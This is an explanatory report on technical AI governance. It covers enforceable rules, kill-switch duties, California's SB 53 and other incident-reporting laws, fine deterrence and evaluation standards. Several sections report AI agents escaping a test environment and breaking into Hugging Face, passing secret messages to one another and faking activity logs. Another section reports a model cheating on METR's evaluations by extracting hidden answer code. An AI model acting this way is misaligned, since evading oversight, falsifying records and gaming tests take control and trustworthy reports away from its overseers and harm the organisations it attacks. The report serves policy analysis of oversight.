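# Technical governance of AI: compliance protocols, evaluation standards and the emergency off switch

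## What technical governance is and what makes a rule enforceable

Technical governance of AI is the engineering side of AI regulation. It covers the tests, records, audits, hardware checks and shutdown controls that let a government or an auditor find out whether an AI company is following a rule, and act if it isn't. Legislators decide what the rule should be, and engineers work out whether anyone can measure what it regulates and whether there is a way to correct a violation.

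The term "technical governance" comes from *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024), which defines it as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". The paper uses "governance" to mean the processes and structures through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI. Technical work can support governance in three ways. It can identify where a government needs to intervene. For example, someone who tracks progress in AI video generation can forecast a rise in deepfakes. It can also inform a choice between policies, such as requiring companies to register their models or to disclose information about them. Finally, it can improve the available options by providing ways to enforce a rule or comply with it. A better method of testing a model without access to its internals makes outside audits more useful and strengthens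 the safety requirements that rely on them. Finance has a counterpart in "supervisory technology", the tools that support the oversight of banks.

Reuel and colleagues mapped the field as a grid of six capacities and four targets. The capacities are assessing AI systems, getting access to them, verifying claims about them, securing them, turning legal requirements into technical procedures, and monitoring the industry as a whole. The targets are data, computing hardware, models, and deployment, which means the use of a system in the real world. The unsolved problem in verifying hardware is how to prove where a chip is and what it is computing. In verifying deployment, it is how to prove that the model a customer is using is the one an auditor tested. The paper covers switching a model off only briefly, as one of five "deployment corrections" alongside milder steps such as restricting users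 or features. The main concern there was disruption for businesses that depend on the model.

Reuel and colleagues deliberately distinguish technical governance from AI safety research. Safety research tries to improve the system, while technical governance serves the people who have to govern it and does not in itself make a model safer. For example, a dangerous model stopped by a working off switch is just as dangerous when someone turns it back on. Reuel and colleagues also call many of the tools in their catalogue hypothetical and warn that some could be misused. Chip monitoring that lets a regulator see the largest private training runs could also let a government spy on people who use such chips legitimately.

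The subject became urgent in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The draft is dated July 13, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the breach cannot be the whole reason for the bill. The bill was still in committee on November 26, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported.

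### Models, copies and the parties who hold them

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as the strengths of the connections in a neural network. Training is the long computation that sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them against examples. Inference is every later use of the model, when a computer applies the finished weights to an input and produces an output. Laws in this area usually target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and identify them by the computing power or money used in training, or by the developer's revenue.

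Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them. Even an ordinary commercial model runs as many identical copies at once, spread across racks of machines, and stopping one copy has no effect on the others. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to pursue a goal over many steps, with access to tools, files and the web and with little or no human oversight. It can also hand work to other agents. If it rented a server or scheduled a job before anyone stopped its model, the server and the job keep running.

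Three parties can control how the public uses a model. The developer trains the model, the host owns the computers that run it, and the deployer builds it into a product or process. Suppose a company trains a model and runs it in a cloud provider's data centres, and a hospital builds it into the software that sorts incoming patients. The developer can withdraw the model from its service, the cloud provider can shut down the machines, and the hospital can go back to sorting patients on paper. But the hospital can't stop other customers from using the model, and the cloud provider can't shut down copies in a rival's data centre.

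The meaning of these terms varies, which matters when a statute puts a duty on "the developer". Bengio and colleagues count any organisation that designs, builds or adapts an AI system as a developer, which could include the hospital's software team. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download. Anyone who downloads them can be both host and deployer, and the developer can no longer switch off that copy.

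### Six conditions

A rule about AI is enforceable when it has all of the following:

1. a duty in observable terms, so that two honest people looking at the same facts would agree on whether the company had kept it;
2. a measurement that turns those facts into a result;
3. a verifier with enough access to take the measurement, or to check the company's own;
4. a party able to act, meaning someone who can in practice do what the rule demands;
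5. a sanction that costs more than disobedience earns;
6. an authority with the legal right to impose the sanction.

A rule that lacks any one of these is usually only a request. The company may still comply, out of conviction or fear of bad press, but it can also refuse.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores seven countries and the European Union on similar criteria. Its enforceability criterion covers a rule's legal status, the means of detecting a violation, corrective action, sanctions and routes for review. It scores clarity, measurability and institutional authority separately. It also separates legal force from detail, because voluntary guidance can describe a practice more fully than a statute does and still carry no penalty. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties for private companies and works through guidance,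 requests for information and public disclosure. Developers' own safety frameworks, in which they set danger thresholds and promise responses, have mostly lacked penalties too. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was voluntary.

Other rules are legally binding, but the technology needed to enforce them is missing. Some provisions in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act depend on detecting AI-generated media, which Reuel and colleagues judged in 2024 that existing tools could not do. General standards have a more basic problem. Reuel and colleagues considered the risk-management guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, and ISO, its international counterpart, often too vague for anyone to assess compliance objectively.

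*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) separates measurement from verification. It sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring (detecting what computing power is doing), verification (proving that a claim about compliance is true) and enforcement (constraining or penalising). If a company meters its own computing and outsiders must take its word for the reading, the computing has been measured but the outsiders have verified nothing. *Position* (2026), which argues that tests of behaviour cannot verify the safety claims governance now demands, applies a similar distinction to policy documents. Its table records whether outsiders could verify a claim with the access they have today, and treats legal sufficiency separately.

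Lacking a way to measure compliance can also make a rule harsher in practice. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The duty was clear and the department had the power to impose it, but Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. Roll Call reported that the company suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. A missing measurement therefore makes a rule effectively voluntary only when the authority behind it is weak, because a cautious company facing a strong authority will restrict more than the rule requires.

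### One hour to stop a model

Take a rule that sounds precise: a developer must be able to stop its model within one hour.

A rule that a developer must be able to stop its model is hard to enforce, because an inspector can't observe an ability until someone uses it. A company that has never stopped its model can claim to be in compliance for years. The rule could instead require a drill, in which the developer stops the model on a date the inspector picks. A full drill would cut off every customer, so the developer will want to stop only a fraction of the machines, which is weaker evidence that it can stop them all.

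"Stop" could mean that the developer refuses new requests, or that it also ends requests in progress. It could still allow the company's own staff to use the model, or a training run to continue. Even if the developer halted all computation, an agent's passwords could remain valid. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists stopping inference, ending user access, suspending particular accounts and shutting down as separate abilities, but it doesn't define shutting down or set a time limit in hours for any of them. A usable definition might require that no machine the developer owns or rents is computing with the model's weights, for anyone or for any purpose, and that the developer has revoked every credential held by agents running on the model.

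A one-hour deadline also needs a defined starting point. The hour could start when the problem begins, when the developer notices it, when an official sends an order, or when an employee reads the order. Suppose an official emails the order at 2:00 on a Sunday morning and an employee opens it at 7:30. The company is then four and a half hours late if the hour started when the order was sent, but has the full hour left if it started when the order was read. A rule can settle this by requiring a contact point that is staffed day and night, and starting the clock when the order is delivered there.

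The end of the hour is easier to time from outside, but only for the public service. A tester can send a request to every public access point once a minute and note when the last response arrived, which times the stop to within about a minute. This doesn't cover the developer's internal use, and it could miss the same weights running under another product name. The evidence for those is in server logs, which the developer keeps.

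A verifier therefore needs the logs and a way to tell whether they are complete, which is harder to get. An inspector can confirm fairly easily that a given machine has stopped. But to confirm that no other machine is running the model, the inspector needs a full list of machines and has to rely on the one the developer drew up. Reuel and colleagues consider how to prove that the model in service is the one an auditor examined an open question. Proving after a shutdown that the model is not in service anywhere looks harder.

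Who has to act depends on which copies of the model the rule covers. "Its model" certainly includes the copies in the developer's own data centres. It probably includes those on a cloud provider's machines, where the developer can send a stop command but somebody else owns the hardware. A bank that runs a licensed copy on its own servers is a harder case, because the developer can stop that copy only if it built in a remote check or can hold the bank to a stop clause in the contract. Some corporate customers already put kill-switch-like provisions into their agreements with AI vendors, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. If the bank has retrained its copy on its own data, its lawyers may argue that the copy is no longer the developer's model.

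A developer cannot control downloaded or stolen copies of its model, however a rule is worded. A rule that covers those copies requires something the developer cannot do. If the rule excludes them, the developer can comply fully while the model keeps running elsewhere.

If the developer's own copies are still running when the hour ends, the fine has to exceed what the developer gains by keeping them running. A company earning $20 billion a year from a model would take in about $2.3 million an hour, so a flat fine of $1 million for missing the deadline would be less than the revenue lost by shutting the model down for one hour. The unit of time used to calculate the fine also matters. The House bill counts penalties by the day, and under a daily penalty a company that is two hours late can owe as much as one that is twenty hours late. A fine also doesn't shut down the copies, so once the hour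 has passed the authority needs someone else to turn to, most likely the host, and the host needs its own duty to cut the developer off.

All this requires an authority that has power over both companies and some procedure for correcting its own mistakes. Prabhakar and colleagues have reason to include routes for review, since a mistaken order would shut down the hospital's patient software along with everything else. In the United States, a general power to order such a stop was still only a proposal in late November 2026. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic suggests that an agency can sometimes use a power meant for another purpose to control a model, although that action restricted who could use two models and did not order a stop. An official with neither kind of power can only ask the company to stop.

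## Compliance protocols: turning a written duty into something that can be checked and punished

A compliance protocol is a fixed procedure that produces evidence, at set times and in a set form, that a company has met a duty. Company tax works like this. A firm has to keep books, file a return by a certain date whether or not an inspector asks, and correct its mistakes or pay a penalty. A full protocol for a frontier AI model has eight steps. The law sets a duty, and the company publishes a safety framework, tests the model at set points, keeps records, reports to a regulator, gives notice of incidents, corrects what went wrong, and pays a penalty if it broke the rule. The later steps depend on the earlier ones. For example, a regulator will struggle to punish a company for skipping a test if the company never had to keep a record of its tests.

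California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first US law to combine most of these steps. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and its main provisions took effect on January 1, 2026. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch, as Mission Local recounts. SB 53's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its principles on "trust but verify", though the statute relies more on trust than on verification.

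### SB 53 step by step

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control.

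The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The Act leaves the content to the company. A California Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A developer that rarely uses outside assessors can describe that as its approach.

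When a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. But "deploy" means making the model available to a third party for something other than development or evaluation, so the developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use. For internal use, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessment every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses.

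**Records.** The Act covers this step least. A company that redacts part of a published document must keep the full text for five years, but that is the Act's only retention period. The Act doesn't require companies to keep test logs or record which version of a model they tested. If the Attorney General later suspects that a company skipped a test, the case may depend on whatever the company happened to save.

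**Reports and incidents.** The summaries that go to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't compare what a company told the state with what it told the public. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law doesn't define "discover", as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warned company lawyers. The report can be very short, but it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

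SB 53 has no correction step. It gives no agency the power to make a developer repeat a test, fix a fault or hold back a model.

Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow the company's own framework, and making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

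### An attack that missed the reporting threshold

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of this system. OpenAI disclosed its part voluntarily. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds require actual harm. A developer would have no duty to report the theft of a frontier model's weights under the heading that covers it unless the theft led to death or bodily injury. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) split this into three elements. The model must have used deceptive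 techniques, it must have done so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and the episode must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". They thought the first two were arguable and the third was the hardest to satisfy, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That makes the case for deception much stronger than it was when the state official spoke. It doesn't settle the third element, and a company that wanted to stay silent could still have argued that it had nothing to report.

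Arnold and Llerena object to the definition because officials need the report to judge whether an event shows deception or a higher risk of catastrophe, so the law shouldn't require those findings before anyone files a report. They would instead require a report when the information is likely to change the government's view of the risk. CalMatters reported that in November a panel of experts convened by Newsom recommended wider incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline alone would have made no difference in July, because no deadline applied.

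The most developed defence of SB 53 treats it as a way of collecting evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, describes a dilemma in which acting too early may lock in bad policy and waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, which later laws can draw on. The study identifies three choices that California has to make early on: which companies to cover, how much detail to expect in a framework, and how to sort incoming information about incidents. It also concludes that the state must ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The law served that purpose badly in July, when the year's most informative incident became public without its help.

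The Act gives government bodies little means of verifying what companies claim, although Singer and colleagues also say the approach empowers them to do so. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports it receives but has no power under the Act to inspect a company or run a test. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would rest on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) likewise found that the Act provides disclosure of intentions when it should provide verified compliance.

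### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign in December was much closer to California's law. According to her office's announcement, it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

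Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also sets a 72-hour deadline. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that the law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits, although those duties begin only in 2028. The faster deadlines help less than they appear to because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so an event that falls outside California's rule also falls outside the other two.

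The EU's AI Act, by contrast, puts the main safety duties in the law itself. A company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", a category based on training compute and capabilities, must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025, turns these duties into a procedure. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and, by the time they release each model, a report on its risks. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. The Commission has been able to fine companies under the Act since August 2, 2026, and can also restrict or withdraw a model.

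The EU's incident rule also may not cover the Hugging Face attack. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the Act's "serious harm to property" appears to mean harm to physical objects, which a break-in to a company's servers doesn't cause. In its guidelines, the Commission has acknowledged the mismatch. The Code, which is voluntary, fills part of the gap by giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

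### Rules that a company can rewrite

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on frontier regulation, based on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. California has made published frameworks binding, so a company that promises a test and doesn't run it breaks the law, where before it risked only embarrassment. However, companies write their own frameworks and can later change what they promised.

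SB 53 allows a large developer to weaken its own framework. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the justification. Suppose a framework forbids the release of any model that crosses a danger threshold, and a test on March 1 shows that a model has crossed it. The company raises the threshold on March 5, releases the model on March 10 and publishes the new framework with its reasons on April 2. As long as its public statements in between were truthful, it has arguably complied with the Act throughout.

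In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It replaced the commitment with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

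The argument is serious, but it supports a rule that binds all the companies rather than a weaker policy at one of them. If five companies are racing and only the most careful one stops, the other four keep going, and the careful company loses its influence over how the technology develops. But the same reasoning applies to any burdensome promise that a company makes alone. It would justify weakening the policy as soon as it became a burden, which is also when the public would most want it to hold.

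Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so its policy may not have been the document that bound it in California. SB 53 would have allowed a similar change to that framework. Anthropic at least announced its change, whereas KQED reported a warning from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades the leading AI companies, that many developers were "quietly" walking back their safety commitments. SB 53 makes that harder, because a company has to explain a material change in public and may prefer to keep its promise. The EU's rule offers firmer protection, because a company that rewrites its framework still owes the evaluation and risk reduction that the AI Act requires.

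President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). These commitments go beyond SB 53, which doesn't require an auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force, so a signatory could dismiss its auditor without breaking any law.

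### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the modern theory of deterrence in 1968. In its simplest form, a fine deters a company that cares only about money when

p × F > G

where F is the fine, p is the chance that the company ends up paying it, and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule. The chance p is itself a product. If there is a 30% chance that anyone notices a violation, a 50% chance that the authority then brings a case and a 70% chance that it wins, p is about 10%.

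Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue is about to release a model that would bring in another $1 billion a year, or roughly $2.7 million a day. Its framework requires two weeks of safety tests first. Skipping them would gain the company about $38 million, before costs.

SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which the company earns from the new model in about nine hours. The fine wouldn't deter the company even if it were certain to be caught, and if p is 10%, the expected penalty is only $100,000. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so an Attorney General could argue that one skipped testing programme contains several. At that p, however, the Attorney General would need to prove 384 violations for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

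The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so for this company the maximum is $600 million. That is enough to deter the two-week shortcut if p is above 6.4%. At a p of 5%, the expected fine is $30 million, which is less than the shortcut is worth. A violation that brought the release forward by three months would be worth $250 million, and p would have to exceed 42% to deter it. Actual fines may be lower than the maximum, because the Commission has to take the gravity and duration of a violation into account. If it usually fined companies a tenth of the maximum, even the two-week shortcut would be profitable unless p exceeded 64%.

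Courts can also take away the profit from a violation (disgorgement). The company then loses F + G when it is caught, so the condition becomes F > G × (1 − p) / p. This helps a great deal when p is high, but when p is 10%, the fine still has to be more than nine times the gain, because the company keeps its profit the nine times out of ten it isn't caught.

The formula leaves out other things that matter to companies, such as lost customers, resignations and executives who want to obey the law, but it does show where SB 53 is weakest. The fine is too small for the largest developers at any p, and p is probably low. The Act tries to raise p mainly by protecting whistleblowers, but this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside those roles who notices a skipped test has to rely on California's general whistleblower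 law. Newsom's panel proposed extending the special protection to contractors and former employees. A legislature can increase F by changing a number in the statute, but raising p requires records, access and people who know what to look for.

### Enforcement so far

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that Mission Local covered, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." California's first big case against a frontier developer over its safety practices has relied on older law.

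California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and then widened it. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand for information about other cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by letting agents into other organisations' systems. It also claims that the unsafe testing is a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community. The complaint states that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during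 testing, though these reports don't amount to 80 confirmed attacks.

The choice of law makes sense because SB 53 would let Bonta seek only money, and he wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works. These would include monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The civil penalty he seeks is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty incidents would cost each defendant $200,000. If the court instead counted every person who received a misleading statement, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion for a million recipients.

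OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions and nobody outside the company knows the full scope of the problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims. If the deception claim succeeds, it will give some legal weight to voluntary promises, including those in the White House Accord, because a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have could face a similar suit.

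A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry on September 30, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). An inquiry can lead to a case, but it is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

The European Commission's procedure usually begins with a request for documents or information. Since August 2026, a company that ignores a formal request, or answers it with false or incomplete information, has risked the same 3% fine as one that breaks a safety duty. This gives the Commission an advantage over California, because it can punish a company for not answering without first proving that the model was dangerous.

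### Industry's case against prescriptive duties

Companies' main objection to detailed rules is that advances in the technology will make them outdated. A legislature might have required a test in 2024 that every model passed by 2026, and developers would still have to run it. For this reason, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reported that Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it requires disclosure and avoids technical prescriptions.

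The other objection is cost. In 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year later, after the attack, OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor their models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements might be necessary but could also become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals. OpenAI has reported such costs itself, saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

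The $500 million revenue threshold removes much of the objection about small firms, since the framework duty doesn't apply below it. A smaller developer that trains a model above the computing threshold still has to publish a basic report and give notice of incidents, but this costs little. The monitoring that OpenAI proposed would cost far more, so whether it protects large developers from smaller competitors depends on whether legislators apply it only to firms above the revenue threshold.

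The objection about speed is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but it does little to undermine a requirement for evidence. A law can let a developer choose its tests and still require it to record which version of the model it tested, when, and with what result, and to keep those records where an outsider can examine them. Those requirements would not go out of date when a new model appeared. They would also have been useful in July, when the state had to learn about the attack from the company whose agents carried it out.

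## Evaluation standards: how a test result becomes a legal threshold

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The main frontier AI laws all rely on evaluations at some point, but none sets a pass mark. SB 53 holds a company to a threshold it chose itself, and the EU's AI Act leaves the details to standards and codes. If a test result decides whether a company can release a model, two laboratories testing the same model should get the same result, but in 2026 they could easily have got very different ones.

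### From a feared harm to a decision

Suppose a legislature worries that an AI agent could break into a company's network without human help. An evaluator builds a simulated company network, plants a file on one of its machines and lets the agent try to read it. The legislature then bars developers from releasing any agent that reads the file in at least 20% of attempts, unless they add extra safeguards.

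A standard first has to define the harm, including the target and how well people defend it. "A company's network" is too vague, because a model that can break into the network of a dentist with an old router may be useless against a bank with a security team on duty all night.

The task is only a proxy for that harm. A success may overstate the danger because a simulated network usually has no staff who notice an intruder and lock it out, while a failure may understate it because the simulation leaves out a real company's careless employees and forgotten machines. Both laboratories need to use the same version of the network, and the standard should set out the evidence that success in the simulation predicts success outside it.

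Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into getting a model's best performance, and it can change the result more than anything else. If one laboratory gives an agent a single attempt and records a 20% success rate, another that allows five independent attempts and counts the best one will record 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. A commercial model may also refuse to attack anything, so the test measures its refusals more than its skill. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often give the US government's evaluators versions with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason. A standard therefore has to fix the version of the model, the state of its safeguards, its tools, its computing budget and the number of attempts.

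Even when a test only checks whether the agent reads the file, some runs are hard to score. The agent might find the file's contents in the evaluator's own notes, or the simulation might crash halfway through. The evaluator has to decide in advance whether to count such runs as successes, count them as failures or exclude them.

The 20% threshold is a political choice about how much risk to accept, and engineers have no special authority over it. But they can point out that the law leaves open whether the 20% applies to the rate the evaluator observed or to the highest true rate consistent with the evidence, which can be far apart.

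Finally, the law has to specify the consequence of the result. Here the developer must add safeguards before release, so somebody has to test the model again with the safeguards on and set a passing score. Without that second threshold, the developer could add a weak filter and release the model.

### Who writes the standards

Most technical standards come from private bodies in which national committees and industry experts agree on a text. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, do this internationally, and CEN and CENELEC do it for Europe. Compliance is normally voluntary, but EU law gives some standards a special status. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system or general-purpose model that conforms to a harmonised standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

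The European Commission first asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft and sends it to the national members for comment. The Commission then checks the finished text against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The citation creates the presumption that a company following the standard complies with the Act, and a regulator who thinks otherwise has to overcome it. A company can still choose another method, but it then has to show that the method satisfies the Act.

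The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and expected them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its update of October 2026, notes that the delay was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. To speed up the work, the two bodies decided in October 2025 to skip the formal vote on a draft that members had responded to positively. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this exceptional and temporary. The decision also means that comments on such a draft have to wait for the next version.

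The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, gained its legal effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management, or how a company organises governance, documentation and control over a system's life. This gives companies a clearer way to satisfy Article 17 of the Act, but a quality management standard can't give laboratories a common method for scoring a break-in, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) said the standard "changes everything". The drafts on risk management and logging went out for comment in 2026, and European Parliament Research found that all the other requested standards were still in development in October.

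Standards for frontier models are further behind. European Parliament Research found that the Commission hadn't requested a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Commission points companies to the Code of Practice, but following the Code doesn't create a presumption of conformity. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, doesn't fill the gap either. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office found ISO/IEC 42001 not fully aligned with the Act, which kept it out of the set of harmonised standards.

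A harmonised standard works almost like legislation, although private committees write it. On November 27, 2026, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness in how these committees work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

In the United States, NIST publishes voluntary guidance, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and writes about how to test them. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, Edwards reported. (NIST's documents from October use the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently for the same body.) In early 2026 CAISI released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can score. NIST's *Towards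 Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". The guide covers how to define an evaluation's objective, run the evaluation, and analyse and report the result, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests frontier models, and it publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Shared software removes some accidental differences between laboratories. Government institutes from several countries compare methods through an international network. NIST (2026) described a December 2025 meeting in San Diego that produced a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluations. Neither that consensus nor NIST's guide is legally binding on companies.

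### When the convention decides the number

METR, the nonprofit that later examined the Hugging Face attack, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person needs. It gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR's method amounts to fitting a curve of this form to the results:

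chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task length and β measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance of success is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. METR (2026) considered none of these numbers robust, and judged partly from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

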